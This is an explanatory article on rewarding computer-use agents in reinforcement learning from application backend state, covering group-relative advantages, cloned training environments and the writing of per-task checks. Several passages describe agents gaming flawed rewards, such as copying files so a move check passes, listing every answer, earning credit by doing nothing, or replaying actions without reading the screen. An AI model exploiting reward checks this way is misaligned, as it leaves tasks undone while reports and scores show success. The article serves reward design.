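# Using backend state to reward computer-use agents in reinforcement learning

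## What it means to reward an agent from state it cannot see

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software through its graphical interface, receiving screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and a training algorithm changes the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. If the developers control the software, the reward program can judge an attempt by querying the application's database, opening its files or calling an internal API (an interface meant for other programs), none of which the agent can do.

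An application's backend state is the data it holds behind its interface, such as database rows, files and session variables. A state check is a program that reads this state after an agent attempts a task and returns a reward. Privileged access is the reward program's ability to read backend state when the agent cannot. The usual alternative to a state check is a screen judge, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that decides from screenshots whether the agent did the task. Names for the agents vary. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses "GUI agents" for those that work through screenshots and a mouse, and "computer-using agents" for a wider class that may also work through APIs and command lines.

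Suppose an agent is told to order two boxes of printer paper. It finds the paper, fills the cart, enters the address and clicks the order button, and the page shows "Thank you for your order". But the payment request has timed out, and the orders table in the backend database has no new row. A screen judge looking at that last page would very likely pass the attempt, while a check that queries the orders table would fail it.

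### The training loop

A training task consists of an instruction, an initial state (the environment before the agent begins) and a reward function. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which applies the method to a 397-billion-parameter model, requires the initial state to be reproducible because the agent has to start each task from the same state many times.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. At each step, the policy (the model being trained) receives a screenshot and outputs an action. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), the screenshots are raw, and the policy can use the pointer, type, press keys, scroll, wait, or end the attempt by declaring success or failure. Declaring success is not evidence that the task is done, since the agent in the printer-paper case would wrongly declare it. Hu and colleagues put rollouts at 50 to 200 steps, typically with a reward of 1 at the end for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

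When the rollout ends, the reward program inspects the environment and returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier training of language models used a reward model, a second network that learns to score outputs. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, which for a mathematics problem might compare the model's answer with the known one. For a shopping task, a query on the orders table serves the same purpose. Hu and colleagues count both executable checks and an evaluator's judgment as verifiable rewards, so the rewards in a paper that uses the term were not necessarily computed from backend state.

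A raw reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since the task may be one that the policy nearly always completes. The common remedy is to run a group of rollouts from the same initial state and score each against the others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For rollout i, with reward rᵢ in a group whose rewards are r, the group-relative advantage is

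Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the tokens (the units of text a model emits) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, with a limit on how far one update can go. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare success therefore pulls hard and a routine one hardly at all. If every rollout gets the same reward, the numerator is zero throughout and the group contributes nothing.

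Suppose an agent is asked to order printer paper in eight rollouts. Three place a real order, two reach the thank-you page without placing one, and three never reach that page. The state check rewards the three real orders, while a screen judge that counts the thank-you page as success rewards five rollouts, including the two that ordered nothing.

| Outcome | Rollouts | Advantage under the state check | Advantage under the screen judge |
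|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the database | 3 | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| Thank-you page, no order | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| No thank-you page | 3 | −0.77 | −1.29 |

The judge's two false positives (rewards for a task not done) change those rollouts' advantages from negative to positive, so training reinforces whatever the agent did in them. They also raise the group mean, which cuts the advantage of the three real successes by 40 percent. A false negative, a reward withheld from a task done correctly, distorts training in the opposite direction.

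The advantage is also coarse. In *Qwen-CUA*, all the tokens the model generates in a rollout share one advantage, because the reward scores only the final state. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards each step: a correctly formatted action that contributes to a solved task gets 1, any other action gets 0, and the normalization runs over all steps of all rollouts in the group. These rewards still depend on the outcome of the whole attempt, so neither scheme can distinguish a mistaken click, such as the one that lost the order, from useful ones, such as those that found the paper.

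### Hidden state and visible screen

The standard formal model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, a description of decision-making in which the agent sees only part of what determines the result. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, write it with five elements:

- a set of states s, which are hidden and include the backend database;
- a set of actions a, such as clicks and keystrokes;
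- a transition rule that gives the next state after an action;
- a reward R(s,a), which depends on the true state;
- a set of observations o, the screenshots.

The agent learns a policy π(a|o), the probability of each action given the screenshot, to maximize the expected total of R. Hu and colleagues condition the policy on the whole history of screenshots and actions. This is more accurate because an agent often needs to remember an earlier page, but the shorter notation is enough for most purposes.

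A state check is meant to compute R(s,a). A trainer without access to s has to estimate the reward from the screen, which Cao and colleagues write as R̂(o,a). In the printer-paper case, the same thank-you page appears whether or not the orders table contains a row for the order. R is 1 if the row exists and 0 if it doesn't, but R̂ must return the same value in both states because its input is the same. The best estimate is the average of R over the states that could lie behind the page, weighted by their likelihood. If nine thank-you pages in ten correspond to a real order, that estimate is 0.9, and even the best yes-or-no judge will be wrong one time in ten. Another screenshot, such as one of the order history page, might distinguish the two states, but a better vision model looking only at the thank-you page could not.

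Judges also miss things for more ordinary reasons. Cao and colleagues describe a ride-hailing task in which the agent chose the wrong intermediate stops. The screen judge missed the mistake, but it was clear from the backend variables. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) uses a model's verdict on the final screenshot as the reward, treats it as a noisy binary signal and corrects for the noise. Across three benchmarks, this correction raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over the uncorrected reward.

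A policy can learn from a reward based on hidden state even though it, like the judge, cannot distinguish the two thank-you pages. Privileged access removes error from the reward without giving the policy any new information. Over many rollouts, the update favors actions that lead to real orders more often, given what the policy had seen when it took them. Suppose that some rollouts open the order history before finishing and try again if the order is absent. They will earn more reward, and training will reinforce the habit, although the policy never sees the database. But if the failure leaves no trace on any screen the agent can reach, and nothing the agent does affects its likelihood, the difference in reward is noise and training penalizes sound behavior at random.

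### Reward, critic and teacher

Training can use privileged information in other places than the reward, and papers that advertise it often mean one of these.

One is the critic, a network that many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy, or actor. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, which helps to judge the actor's choices. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gave the two networks different inputs. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block. The critic received the exact positions and velocities of the joints and the block, while the actor received only camera images with depth. The critic learned faster from the full state, which improved the updates to the actor, and it could be discarded after training. By also varying textures, lighting and camera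 position in the simulator, the researchers got policies that worked on a real robot without any real-world training data. The reward also came from the simulator's state, though this use of privileged information has drawn less comment. The arm earned 1 if the block lay within a set distance of its goal.

*Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) recounts in its review of the field that later theory proved early privileged critics give biased updates, and that Baisero and Amato removed the bias in 2022 by letting the critic see the agent's history along with the state. *Le Critique* (2026) applies this idea to language models. GRPO uses the group mean in place of a critic, and a state check works without one.

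The other use of state the agent cannot see is to train a teacher for it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, first trained a driving agent that could read a map of the simulated world showing every lane, traffic light, vehicle and pedestrian. They then trained a second agent, which had only a forward-facing camera, its speed and a navigation command, to imitate the first. The second agent completed every task in the original version of CARLA, a driving benchmark, which no earlier system had done. Similar methods now exist for language-model agents. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains one model as both a teacher with the extra information and a student without it, and *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent whose teacher also sees the next screenshot.

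When a student imitates a teacher that acts on information the student cannot see, it learns a blend of the teacher's actions across cases it cannot tell apart. This problem is called the imitation gap, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites a proof that the resulting policies can be poor. For example, a teacher with access to the orders table would resubmit the printer-paper order exactly when the row was missing. A student that saw the same thank-you page every time would learn to resubmit some of the time, and would occasionally place a duplicate order. A reward from a state check avoids this problem because it scores the actions the policy chose from its own screenshots and never gives it an action to copy. However, the check provides only a single number, while a teacher could supply a correct action at every step.

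### From benchmarks to training

State checks began as a way to grade agents. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website and 812 tasks to carry out on them. It proposes checking the results of an agent's actions rather than comparing the actions with a reference sequence, since most tasks can be done correctly in several ways. In the paper's example, the agent is told to place an order, and the reward function verifies that an order exists. Depending on the task, a program finds the evidence by querying a database, calling the website's API or selecting an element from a page.

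*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to whole desktop computers. Its 369 tasks run in virtual machines. After each attempt, a script retrieves the relevant data, such as the finished spreadsheet, and passes it to one of 134 evaluation functions. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script looks in the browser's cookie store. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) did the same for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps. Its checks use a debugging tool to access the file system, settings and app databases, and they look for new and deleted rows in the databases. Rawles and colleagues argue that such checks keep working when the interface changes, and that the same code works for many apps because apps tend to store data in similar ways.

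None of these benchmarks relies only on backend state. Rawles and colleagues read the screen's interface elements where inspecting the state was impractical, as with a timer that the agent must set but not start. They also list the reward method of *WebArena* as matching web addresses and text, which accurately describes many of its checks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) make "privileged verification" the first of five principles for designing test environments, and judge that seven of ten earlier benchmarks fully satisfy it. One of the seven is VisualWebArena, whose reward method Rawles and colleagues list as matching addresses, text and images. Because checks can vary within a benchmark, finding out whether a task's reward uses backend state requires looking at the check for that task.

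Using these checks as training rewards required little new in principle, and Rawles and colleagues had already pointed out that their randomly generated tasks would suit reinforcement learning. The obstacle was mostly scale. Lai and colleagues found the original *OSWorld* machines resource-intensive and unstable when many ran at once, so they rebuilt the system to run several thousand desktops in parallel and trained a model with rule-based checks. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 48.9% on *OSWorld*, compared with 12.24% for the best model in the original 2024 paper, but it could also call APIs rather than working only through the interface. Cao and colleagues had a model write small imitation apps with built-in reward functions.

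### What a designer has to find out

A reward can be wrong even when it is computed from the true state. D'Oro and colleagues call verification by privileged access "deterministic and tamper-proof", while Hu and colleagues are more cautious and do not assume that verifiable rewards are complete or impossible to game. This caution seems justified by an example from Cao and colleagues, in which the task is to order a beef burger without onions. The reward gives half its value if the cart has a burger and half if the cart has no onion. They note that a burger with onions scores 0.5, but an empty cart also scores 0.5. An agent that does nothing therefore gets half the reward, even though the check is deterministic and reads the right variables.

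A reward based on a correct verdict can also reinforce unwanted behavior. A query that looks for the printer-paper order will pass a rollout that also signed the office up for a monthly delivery, or one that made forty pointless clicks before placing the order. The policy learns from every rollout that passes, including those that satisfy the query in ways its author never thought of.

Another question is how much of the success learned in training carries over to the production environment, the live software with real accounts and consequences. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a frontier model's successful action sequences on *OSWorld* and replayed them with a script of about one megabyte that never looked at the screen. The script scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the model. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen between attempts, the model scored 45.7%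 and the script 6.9%. Both benchmarks check the backend state, but on *OSWorld* that check could not distinguish an agent that can use a computer from a script replaying recorded actions.

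## Getting an environment whose backend can be read

A reward program can read an application's backend only if the trainer controls the machine that holds it, and a live shopping site's machine belongs to the shop. Live sites are also bad places to learn by trial and error. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that a half-trained agent clicks at random, deletes data and may buy a $5,000 item. If a site changes its layout overnight, actions that were correct the day before can become misleading examples. *CUA-Gym* adds that logins and request limits obstruct training, and that a trainer cannot reset the site between attempts. Trainers therefore use software they can run themselves, either a real program they install or an imitation they build.

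Amazon AGI Lab asks five things of a training site, based on its own experience rather than on published measurements:

- **Realism.** The page structure, layout and scripts should be close enough to the open web for skills to carry over.
- **Explorability.** Controls off the expected path have to work too. An agent trained among dead buttons learns one smooth route and fails when anything disturbs it.
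- **Varied data.** The site needs many records and layouts, so that it can support tasks that differ in structure and difficulty.
- **Correct verifiers.** Training will optimize for whatever errors the reward program makes.
- **Stable infrastructure.** Timeouts, erratic behavior and unreliable resets make the training itself unstable.

Real software meets the first two requirements almost automatically, but running thousands of copies takes a lot of computing resources. A small imitation starts and resets quickly but is less realistic.

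### Real programs in virtual machines

The most faithful option is to install the actual program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The agent sees the same menus, dialogs and quirks as any other user, and nobody has to write the application. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs, creative software and development tools. *CUA-Gym* did it for 16.

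Reading the state takes most of the work because desktop programs keep it in different places. Wei and colleagues had a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs) list what each application stores and pick the most reliable way to read it. For a browser, that may be the developer debugging connection or the small databases in the user's profile. LibreOffice has its own programming interface, UNO. Some Linux programs can be queried over D-Bus, the system's message channel, and in other cases the checker parses the saved file. The agent wrapped these channels in a Python program for each application, with 17.7 queries on average, and tested it against the running application on cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

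An agent's unsaved edits may exist only in memory, so the evaluation program tries to save the document before running the check. This avoids some unfair failures, but it also lets an agent pass after forgetting to save. Other results are hard to read from state. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a query can confirm that an arrow exists but may not show whether it visibly joins the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with such a condition and left them out of their set of 1,000.

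Preparing the initial state can also go wrong, and *CUA-Gym* keeps a file of known problems for each application. For example, the Python library openpyxl writes formulas into a spreadsheet but does not compute them, so a program reading the file finds no results until LibreOffice or Excel has opened the spreadsheet. A graphical program launched without a display setting fails silently, so the agent would start the task with an empty desktop.

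Real software is the natural choice for an agent that will work in that software. However, each rollout needs its own virtual machine, and this approach does not work for services such as Gmail or Slack, which run on their owners' servers.

### Building a clone, step by step

For those services, trainers build a clone, a sandboxed imitation whose code and data they control. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, built six clones, called FaraEnvs, for email, a calendar, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, a marketplace and scheduling. *CUA-Gym* has 94, chosen using occupational statistics and data on software use. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, tried to clone well over a hundred sites with almost no human help. All three teams used coding agents to program the clones, and their methods are similar enough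 to describe together.

The build begins with a record of the original application. Awadallah and colleagues recorded people using it, which shows how it responds as well as how it looks. Chae and colleagues supplied only screenshots, so their coding agent had to infer what each button does. The agent then writes a specification from this material. The specification in *CUA-Gym* describes the features, the kinds of record the site stores and the layout of each page, and includes a ranked list of work to do. Later tests compare the finished site with the specification, so a feature left out of the specification may go unnoticed.

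For the FaraEnvs, the agent then wrote the code, which consisted of a frontend (the part that runs in the browser) built with the React library, an API through which the frontend sends its requests, and a SQLite database, which keeps all its tables in one file. Much of an application's behavior depends on the rules that connect its records. In *CUA-Gym*'s clone of the project tracker Jira, a task can join a work period only if both belong to the same project, and it can move only between the stages that the workflow allows. The clone computes a task's column on the board from its stage. If it stored the column separately, the board could show a task as done while the database had it in progress, and a correct check of the database would then contradict what the screen showed.

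An empty application supports few tasks, so a script fills the database with seed data. Awadallah and colleagues derive this data from a short story about a user. Their email clone contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with recurring colleagues, project threads and calendar invitations that agree with one another. Because the data is consistent, tasks can require an agent to combine information from several messages.

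The first version of a clone rarely works. The coding agent looks for faults by operating the site through Playwright, a tool that controls a browser from a script. Chae and colleagues have it write bug reports with the steps to reproduce each fault, the expected and actual behavior, and a screenshot. On one retail site it found missing sections of the homepage, truncated text and layout differences between the desktop and mobile versions. In *CUA-Gym*, a separate agent tries every interactive element and inspects the code for buttons that do nothing and for changes that the state tracker misses. A missed change is especially harmful because the page looks right, but the state used for the check doesn't include what the computer-use agent did. Testing and repair alternate until no serious fault remains or the budget runs out.

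Finally, people test the clone. Awadallah and colleagues usually needed three to five rounds of human review, and the coding agent made repairs after each. Early versions had dead buttons, missing edge cases and inconsistent state changes. Chae and colleagues used people only to measure quality at the end. Four graduate students, two for each set of 15 examples, rated the clones' appearance at 4.7 out of 5. Navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked in 88% of cases and search in 81%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a clone's appearance doesn't reliably show how well it works. Faults in search are also serious because so many web tasks begin with it.

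### Building less than a whole site

A trainer who needs an environment for one task can leave out most of the application. Cao and colleagues first let an agent attempt the task on the real app, a mini-app inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. They keep the screenshots and actions even if the attempt fails, because these still show the app's design and how its pages connect. A model then writes a small web application sized for a phone screen, with a local database in place of network requests. The model has to include distractors, such as other dishes on a menu, so that the right item is not the only one. It also writes a test script that performs the ideal sequence of actions and confirms that the reward appears at the end.

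This keeps each program small enough for a model to write reliably, but the result may support little beyond the expected route, the weakness described in Amazon AGI Lab's second requirement. Cao and colleagues measured complexity using successful attempts of at most 20 steps, which averaged only about 5.6 steps.

*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts by describing each site as a finite-state machine, which is a list of possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. A state consists of the current page and that page's variables, such as the search text, the chosen filters or the contents of the cart. Each action has a precondition and an effect. For example, "Add to cart" may require that the user has chosen a size and color. One set of models writes and corrects the machine, and a coding agent then turns it into a website that runs entirely in the browser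 on mock data.

Since the machine lists every possible move, a program can find routes to a goal without any agent. It tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, until it reaches a goal state. A script replays each route on the finished site, and Wu and colleagues discard any that break because a button is missing or does nothing. Success is then defined exactly as reaching a goal state. But the machine can do only what its author wrote down, and the replay tests the site only along the routes the program found. Wu and colleagues also trained on individual steps from the recorded routes, with rewards based partly on screen coordinates, rather than by trial and error on their 29 sites. Their results therefore give little evidence of how well such sites would work with a policy that explores them.

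### Setting, resetting and separating the state

Group-relative training requires every rollout of a task to begin from the same state. Otherwise, part of the difference in reward may come from a difference in starting state, such as a cart that was already full. With virtual machines, the usual solution is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole computer. *CUA-Gym* keeps 2,000 machines running. When a rollout begins, a router finds an idle machine and restores the task's snapshot, and after the rollout it returns the machine to a clean state.

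Clones allow a lighter method called state injection, in which a program writes the initial state directly into the running application. The same email clone in *CUA-Gym* can open with an empty inbox, a few threads about a deadline or a large backlog, with no change to its code. Every clone in the collection has the same small API. One command sets the initial state, another changes only the current state, and a third resets both to the default data. A query returns both states and the state diff, which lists the records or fields that changed between the start and end of the rollout. The diff leaves out fields that change when the agent only looks at something, such as the time of the last view. Confusing the first two commands is a known pitfall. If a set-up script writes only to the current state, the diff will attribute the script's changes to the agent.

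Parallel rollouts must also not affect one another. Each update in *CUA-Gym* uses 16 rollouts of each of 128 tasks, or 2,048 in all. Suppose the 16 attempts at ordering printer paper shared one database. Once one succeeded, a check for the right row in the orders table would pass the other 15, whatever they did. Sharing could also cause false negatives, for instance if one rollout emptied a cart that another was filling.

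Giving every rollout its own copy of the application keeps rollouts from changing each other's data, but uses more memory and processing power. The cloned applications in *CUA-Gym* use session isolation instead. Each rollout gets a random identifier, which it sends with every request, and the application keeps separate data for each identifier. Many rollouts can then share one running program, which deletes a session's data after the session has gone unused for an hour.

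A reset can fail without any visible error. Some of Chae and colleagues' clones fill their databases with random data, and their reset scripts did not always preserve the random seed, the number that makes a random process repeatable. After such a reset, the cheapest apartment in Columbus might have a different name, while the check still used the old one. This was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in their human evaluation. Rerunning the program that computes the expected answer fixes the problem, but comparing the state after two consecutive resets before training starts is a simpler safeguard.

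Environments also crash. Giving a crashed attempt a reward of 0 would penalize whatever the agent was doing at the time, so Amazon AGI Lab distinguishes invalid attempts from failed ones. *CUA-Gym* aims for 20 rollouts of each task and keeps the first 16 valid ones, discarding those that time out or contain malformed output. This protects the policy from infrastructure faults, but malformed output is usually the policy's own mistake, and discarding the rollout does nothing to discourage it.

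### Costs and failed builds

Three of the teams give enough detail to compare what they spent on model use. The per-task figures are the cost of an environment divided by the number of tasks it supplied.

| Environment | Number built | Cost of each | Tasks in each | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site clone (Chae and colleagues) | 97 usable, from 136 candidates | $3.60 | about 50 | 7 cents |
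| App for one task (Cao and colleagues) | 1,118 | $0.27 | 1 | 27 cents |
| Site from a state machine (Wu and colleagues) | 29 | $3.77 | about 42 | 9 cents |

The reported costs don't cover quite the same work. Chae and colleagues include debugging and task writing, which together with the build took an average of 83.5 minutes per site. If their $3.60 is an average over all 136 candidates, each usable site cost about $5 and each task about 10 cents. The figure for Wu and colleagues leaves out $65.84 for writing instructions. Even so, their 27-cent apps cost the most per task, because a trainer can use each app for only one task.

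These sums are all small compared with the cost of training. Training *CUA-Gym*'s smaller model took 192 high-end GPUs about five days. Faulty builds are a bigger problem than fees, and both teams that counted them found many. Of the 136 sites that Chae and colleagues attempted, 39 (29%) failed, most commonly because start-up scripts were missing or tasks could not be generated. Among sites that ran but had errors, most of the errors came from network port conflicts and browser security settings. The ports conflicted largely because more than a hundred applications shared one server, and running each application in its own container would have avoided these conflicts.

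Cao and colleagues gave the model up to five attempts at each app. Only 27% passed their own test on the first attempt, and 82.65% passed within five. The paper states that only passing environments enter the training pool, but its results section says the team kept the last version of each failed app so the tasks would match those used for training on the real apps. If so, roughly 190 environments in the full set never passed their tests. These apps may be impossible to complete or may give the wrong reward, and any harm they did to training would be reflected in the trained agent's results.

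These builds used models available by early 2026, and a current coding agent should fail less often. The choice of tool also mattered, as Chae and colleagues found that two other coding agents often stopped before a site worked and that smaller open models struggled to notice layout faults.

Imitation apps cost money to build, but they are faster and cheaper to run than live ones. Cao and colleagues measured 4.81 seconds per interaction with the live apps and 0.42 seconds with their imitations. A complete rollout sped up much less, from about 14 minutes to 6, because the agent's computation takes time in either case. They estimate a saving of over $28,000 for 12,000 rollouts, nearly all of it from not renting phones at $0.17 a minute. This somewhat overstates the saving because it treats local execution as free.

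Now that environments are so cheap to build, a trainer has to choose between building more of them and putting more work into each. Awadallah and colleagues argue that the diversity of environments matters more than the volume of data, but that shallow environments add little. *CUA-Gym*, the only one of these papers to test the effect of diversity directly, gives their view only partial support. It trained a model to imitate 3,000 successful rollouts, drawn from either 10 or 80 cloned websites. Using 80 sites instead of 10 modestly improved the model's score on a desktop benchmark. Doubling the number of rollouts from the same 80 sites improved it substantially more. A desktop benchmark may understate the value of varied websites, so the question is still open.

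### What clones leave out

*CUA-Gym* lists the main omissions in its clones:

- login flows;
- connections to third-party services;
- network delay;
- limits on the rate of requests;
- rare server failures.

The clone changes its own data where the original would contact another company's server. The Slack clone does not show who is online, send push notifications or have administrator policies. Chae and colleagues' clones do have sign-up and login pages, which worked in about 95% of the human tests, but the interface their checks use excludes payment and authentication. Sites built around video or documents are harder to copy, and the team suggests using placeholder files for them. Live sites also differ from their clones in layout, advertisements and content that changes by the hour, according to Awadallah and colleagues. Training on the clones still improved agents' performance on the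 live sites.

Clones differ from the originals partly for legal reasons. Before release, *CUA-Gym* gives its clones generic names, removes logos and replaces distinctive colors with neutral ones. It flags clones of financial, medical and government services for human review, and will withhold any clone where even a functional copy of the original is forbidden. Chae and colleagues advise cloning only with permission. A company that trains an agent for its own software avoids this problem, and could use a test installation of the real application instead of a clone.

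The missing faults matter more for training than the missing logos. If every payment in the clone succeeds at once, an order can never fail behind a thank-you page, as it did in the printer-paper example. The policy earns the same reward whether or not it opens the order history to confirm the purchase, so any pressure toward short rollouts will train it to stop checking. Since the trainer owns the code, one remedy is to make a small share of payments fail on purpose and show the failure somewhere the agent can look.

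## Writing the check for one task

Even when a trainer can read and reset an application's backend, someone must decide which records would show that the agent did the task. The instruction rarely settles this. "Order two boxes of printer paper" doesn't specify a brand, an address, or whether the order may include a stapler already in the cart. *CUA-Gym* therefore attaches a longer description to each instruction, for the programs that set up and grade the task. The description states what must exist beforehand, the expected outcome in concrete values (such as a certain cell containing 342.50), and any prerequisites the instruction omits. *CUA-Gym*'s guidelines also exclude requests that have no definite correct result, such as one for a presentation about climate change.

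A designer can use such a description to write a condition on the final state, a limit on what may change, a comparison with a known answer, or a weighted sum of conditions. Many checks combine these.

### Conditions on the final state

The simplest check tests whether the final state has certain properties, however the agent got there. For the printer paper, it might be:

```python
def check(db, start_time):
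    orders = db.orders(placed_after=start_time)
    return (len(orders) == 1
            and orders[0].status == "confirmed"
            and orders[0].items == {"printer paper": 2})
```

Each condition rules out a particular wrong result. The start time rules out old orders in the seed data, the count rules out duplicate orders, and the status rules out an order whose payment timed out. Comparing the complete list of items rules out an order that also includes the stapler. If the last line only required at least two boxes, an order for ten would pass.

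People who write checks easily forget that some actions also remove something. In one *CUA-Gym* task, the agent moves six files from the desktop into folders for invoices, résumés and reports. A file earns credit only if it is in the right folder and no longer on the desktop. Without the second condition, an agent that copied the files would pass. The check uses only file names, so an empty file with the right name would also pass. Comparing each file's contents with the original would prevent that.

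Checking exact counts is a simple way to catch an agent that changes more than it should. In a task from Wei and colleagues, the agent must use the music editor MuseScore to mark the four cello notes in measure 4 as staccato, and no others. One check confirms that measure 4 contains staccato marks, and another that the whole score has exactly four. Together they catch an agent that marks every note. They would still pass a score with one mark in measure 4 and three elsewhere, so a strict check would also verify which notes are marked.

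### Changes the task did not ask for

A condition on the final state covers only the records its author thought of, so it can miss side effects such as an unwanted monthly delivery. A check based on the state diff starts from everything that changed.

Another *CUA-Gym* task uses a clone of a Shopify store with four products. The agent must reassign all products from two vendors to a new one called UnifiedBrands, add a sentence to their descriptions, and leave the other vendors' products alone. Only a T-shirt and a mug qualify, so exactly four fields should change. A strict check could look like this:

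```python
expected = {
    "tshirt.vendor": "UnifiedBrands",
    "tshirt.description": old_tshirt_text + " " + sentence,
    "mug.vendor": "UnifiedBrands",
    "mug.description": old_mug_text + " " + sentence,
}
changed = {field: new_value
           for field, new_value in diff.items()
           if field not in automatic_fields}
return changed == expected
```

The final comparison fails if an intended change is missing or if there is an extra change. The list of automatic fields covers whatever the application changes by itself. Placing an order, for example, may lower a stock count, write a log entry and create a confirmation email. A designer can find these effects by doing the task correctly once and reading the diff. If the list omits one, every correct rollout fails, but if it is too broad, the check can miss real damage.

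A check may not use the diff this way even when one is available. The template in *CUA-Gym* adds credit for expected changes but doesn't test for unexpected ones. One of its example lines awards a quarter of the reward if the first message in a channel has changed, without checking the message's new text. Inserting an item into a list also shifts every later item, and *CUA-Gym* marks a whole list as changed if any position differs. A check that must find one new message should therefore match messages by their identifiers.

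Awadallah and colleagues copy the database before and after the rollout, list the rows that differ with a tool called sqldiff, and have a language model decide whether those rows show the intended change and nothing else. This is easier than judging screenshots because the model reads the exact records. It can also accept an email that makes the requested point in unexpected words. However, the verdict is no longer deterministic. The team uses it to select successful attempts for another model to imitate, so an occasional error adds one bad example. In reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to repeat whatever caused the error. One compromise is to have a program compare the structured fields and reject extra rows, and to use the model only for free text.

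A diff covers only the storage it compares, so a database diff won't show that the agent deleted a file from the desktop. It also won't show a change the agent made and later reversed, which is a limit of all checks on the final state.

### Answers to read-only tasks

Some tasks ask the agent to find something out, so a correct rollout leaves the backend unchanged. The check then compares the agent's final message with an answer computed from the data. Chae and colleagues give an example from a clone of an apartment-listing site. The agent must sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly price of the first. Simplified, the check is:

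```python
# after the reset, before the agent starts
cheapest = site.search(city="Columbus, OH", sort="price")[0]

# after the agent answers
return (cheapest.name in answer
        and price_from(answer) == cheapest.min_price)
```

The search confirms that the task has an answer and supplies the text the agent's answer must include, here "Reed-Hill Apartments". A check for the name alone would pass an answer with the wrong price, so this version also tests the price.

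An agent can also pass by listing every apartment in the city if the check only looks for the right name within the answer. Requiring a fixed answer format prevents this and makes it easier to treat "$1,050" and "1050 dollars" as the same price. If two apartments share the lowest price, the check should accept either, or the task should use another city. Questions with yes-or-no answers are poor training tasks because an agent can often guess correctly.

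Stored answers can also become outdated, as they did when resets changed the random data in some of these clones. Awadallah and colleagues store either the answer or the database query that produces it. The query is safer if the program runs it after each reset and before the agent's first action, because the answer then matches the data the agent will see, and the agent cannot alter the answer. A read-only task should also require an empty state diff, apart from automatic changes, so that an agent that books a viewing while looking up the price does not pass.

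### Adding up conditions

The last form gives each condition a weight and adds the weights of those that hold. For the task of ordering a beef burger without onions, the reward from Cao and colleagues has this general form:

r = α·[burger in cart] + (1 − α)·[no onion in cart]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the brackets' relative weight. With α = 0.5, an empty cart and a burger with onions both score 0.5.

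If half the rollouts in a group add a burger with onions and the others do nothing, this tie gives them all the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn from that group to prefer adding a burger. Changing α doesn't solve the problem. An empty cart earns 1 − α and a burger with onions earns α, so at α = 0.3 adding the burger lowers the reward from 0.7 to 0.3, and training would discourage a necessary step. At α = 0.9, adding the burger raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.9, but removing the onions then adds only 0.1.

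The fault is that the onion condition is true before the agent does anything. The repair is to count it only if there is a burger:

r = [burger in cart] × (α + (1 − α)·[no onion in cart])

| Final cart | Original reward, α = 0.5 | Repaired reward, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fries only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Burger with onions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Burger without onions | 1 | 1 |

*CUA-Gym* recommends the same structure for a task in which the agent must hide a spreadsheet's raw data sheet and leave the summary visible. The agent earns 0.6 for hiding the raw data, and the other 0.4 only if the summary is also still visible. The agent therefore earns nothing for the summary's visibility alone, since the summary was visible from the start.

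A simple general test of a check is to run it on the initial state, where it must score 0. *CUA-Gym* requires this, among other conditions, before accepting a generated check. It tells the model writing the check to award points only for properties that differ between the initial and golden states. Properties true of both can serve only as gates, which make the check return 0 if the agent has damaged something.

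Some of the checks that Wei and colleagues print do not follow this rule. Of the nine they list for the MuseScore task, two pass before the agent starts: the original file exists, and the score has four measures in 4/4 time. Their reward is the fraction of checks passed, so if these nine were the full set, an agent that did nothing would earn 0.22.

If every rollout in a group gets the same 0.22 of free credit, subtracting the group mean removes it. Free credit distorts training when an agent can lose it by working on the task, as happens under the original formula when it adds a burger with onions. Similarly, an agent editing a musical score may accidentally add a measure and lose points that an idle agent keeps.

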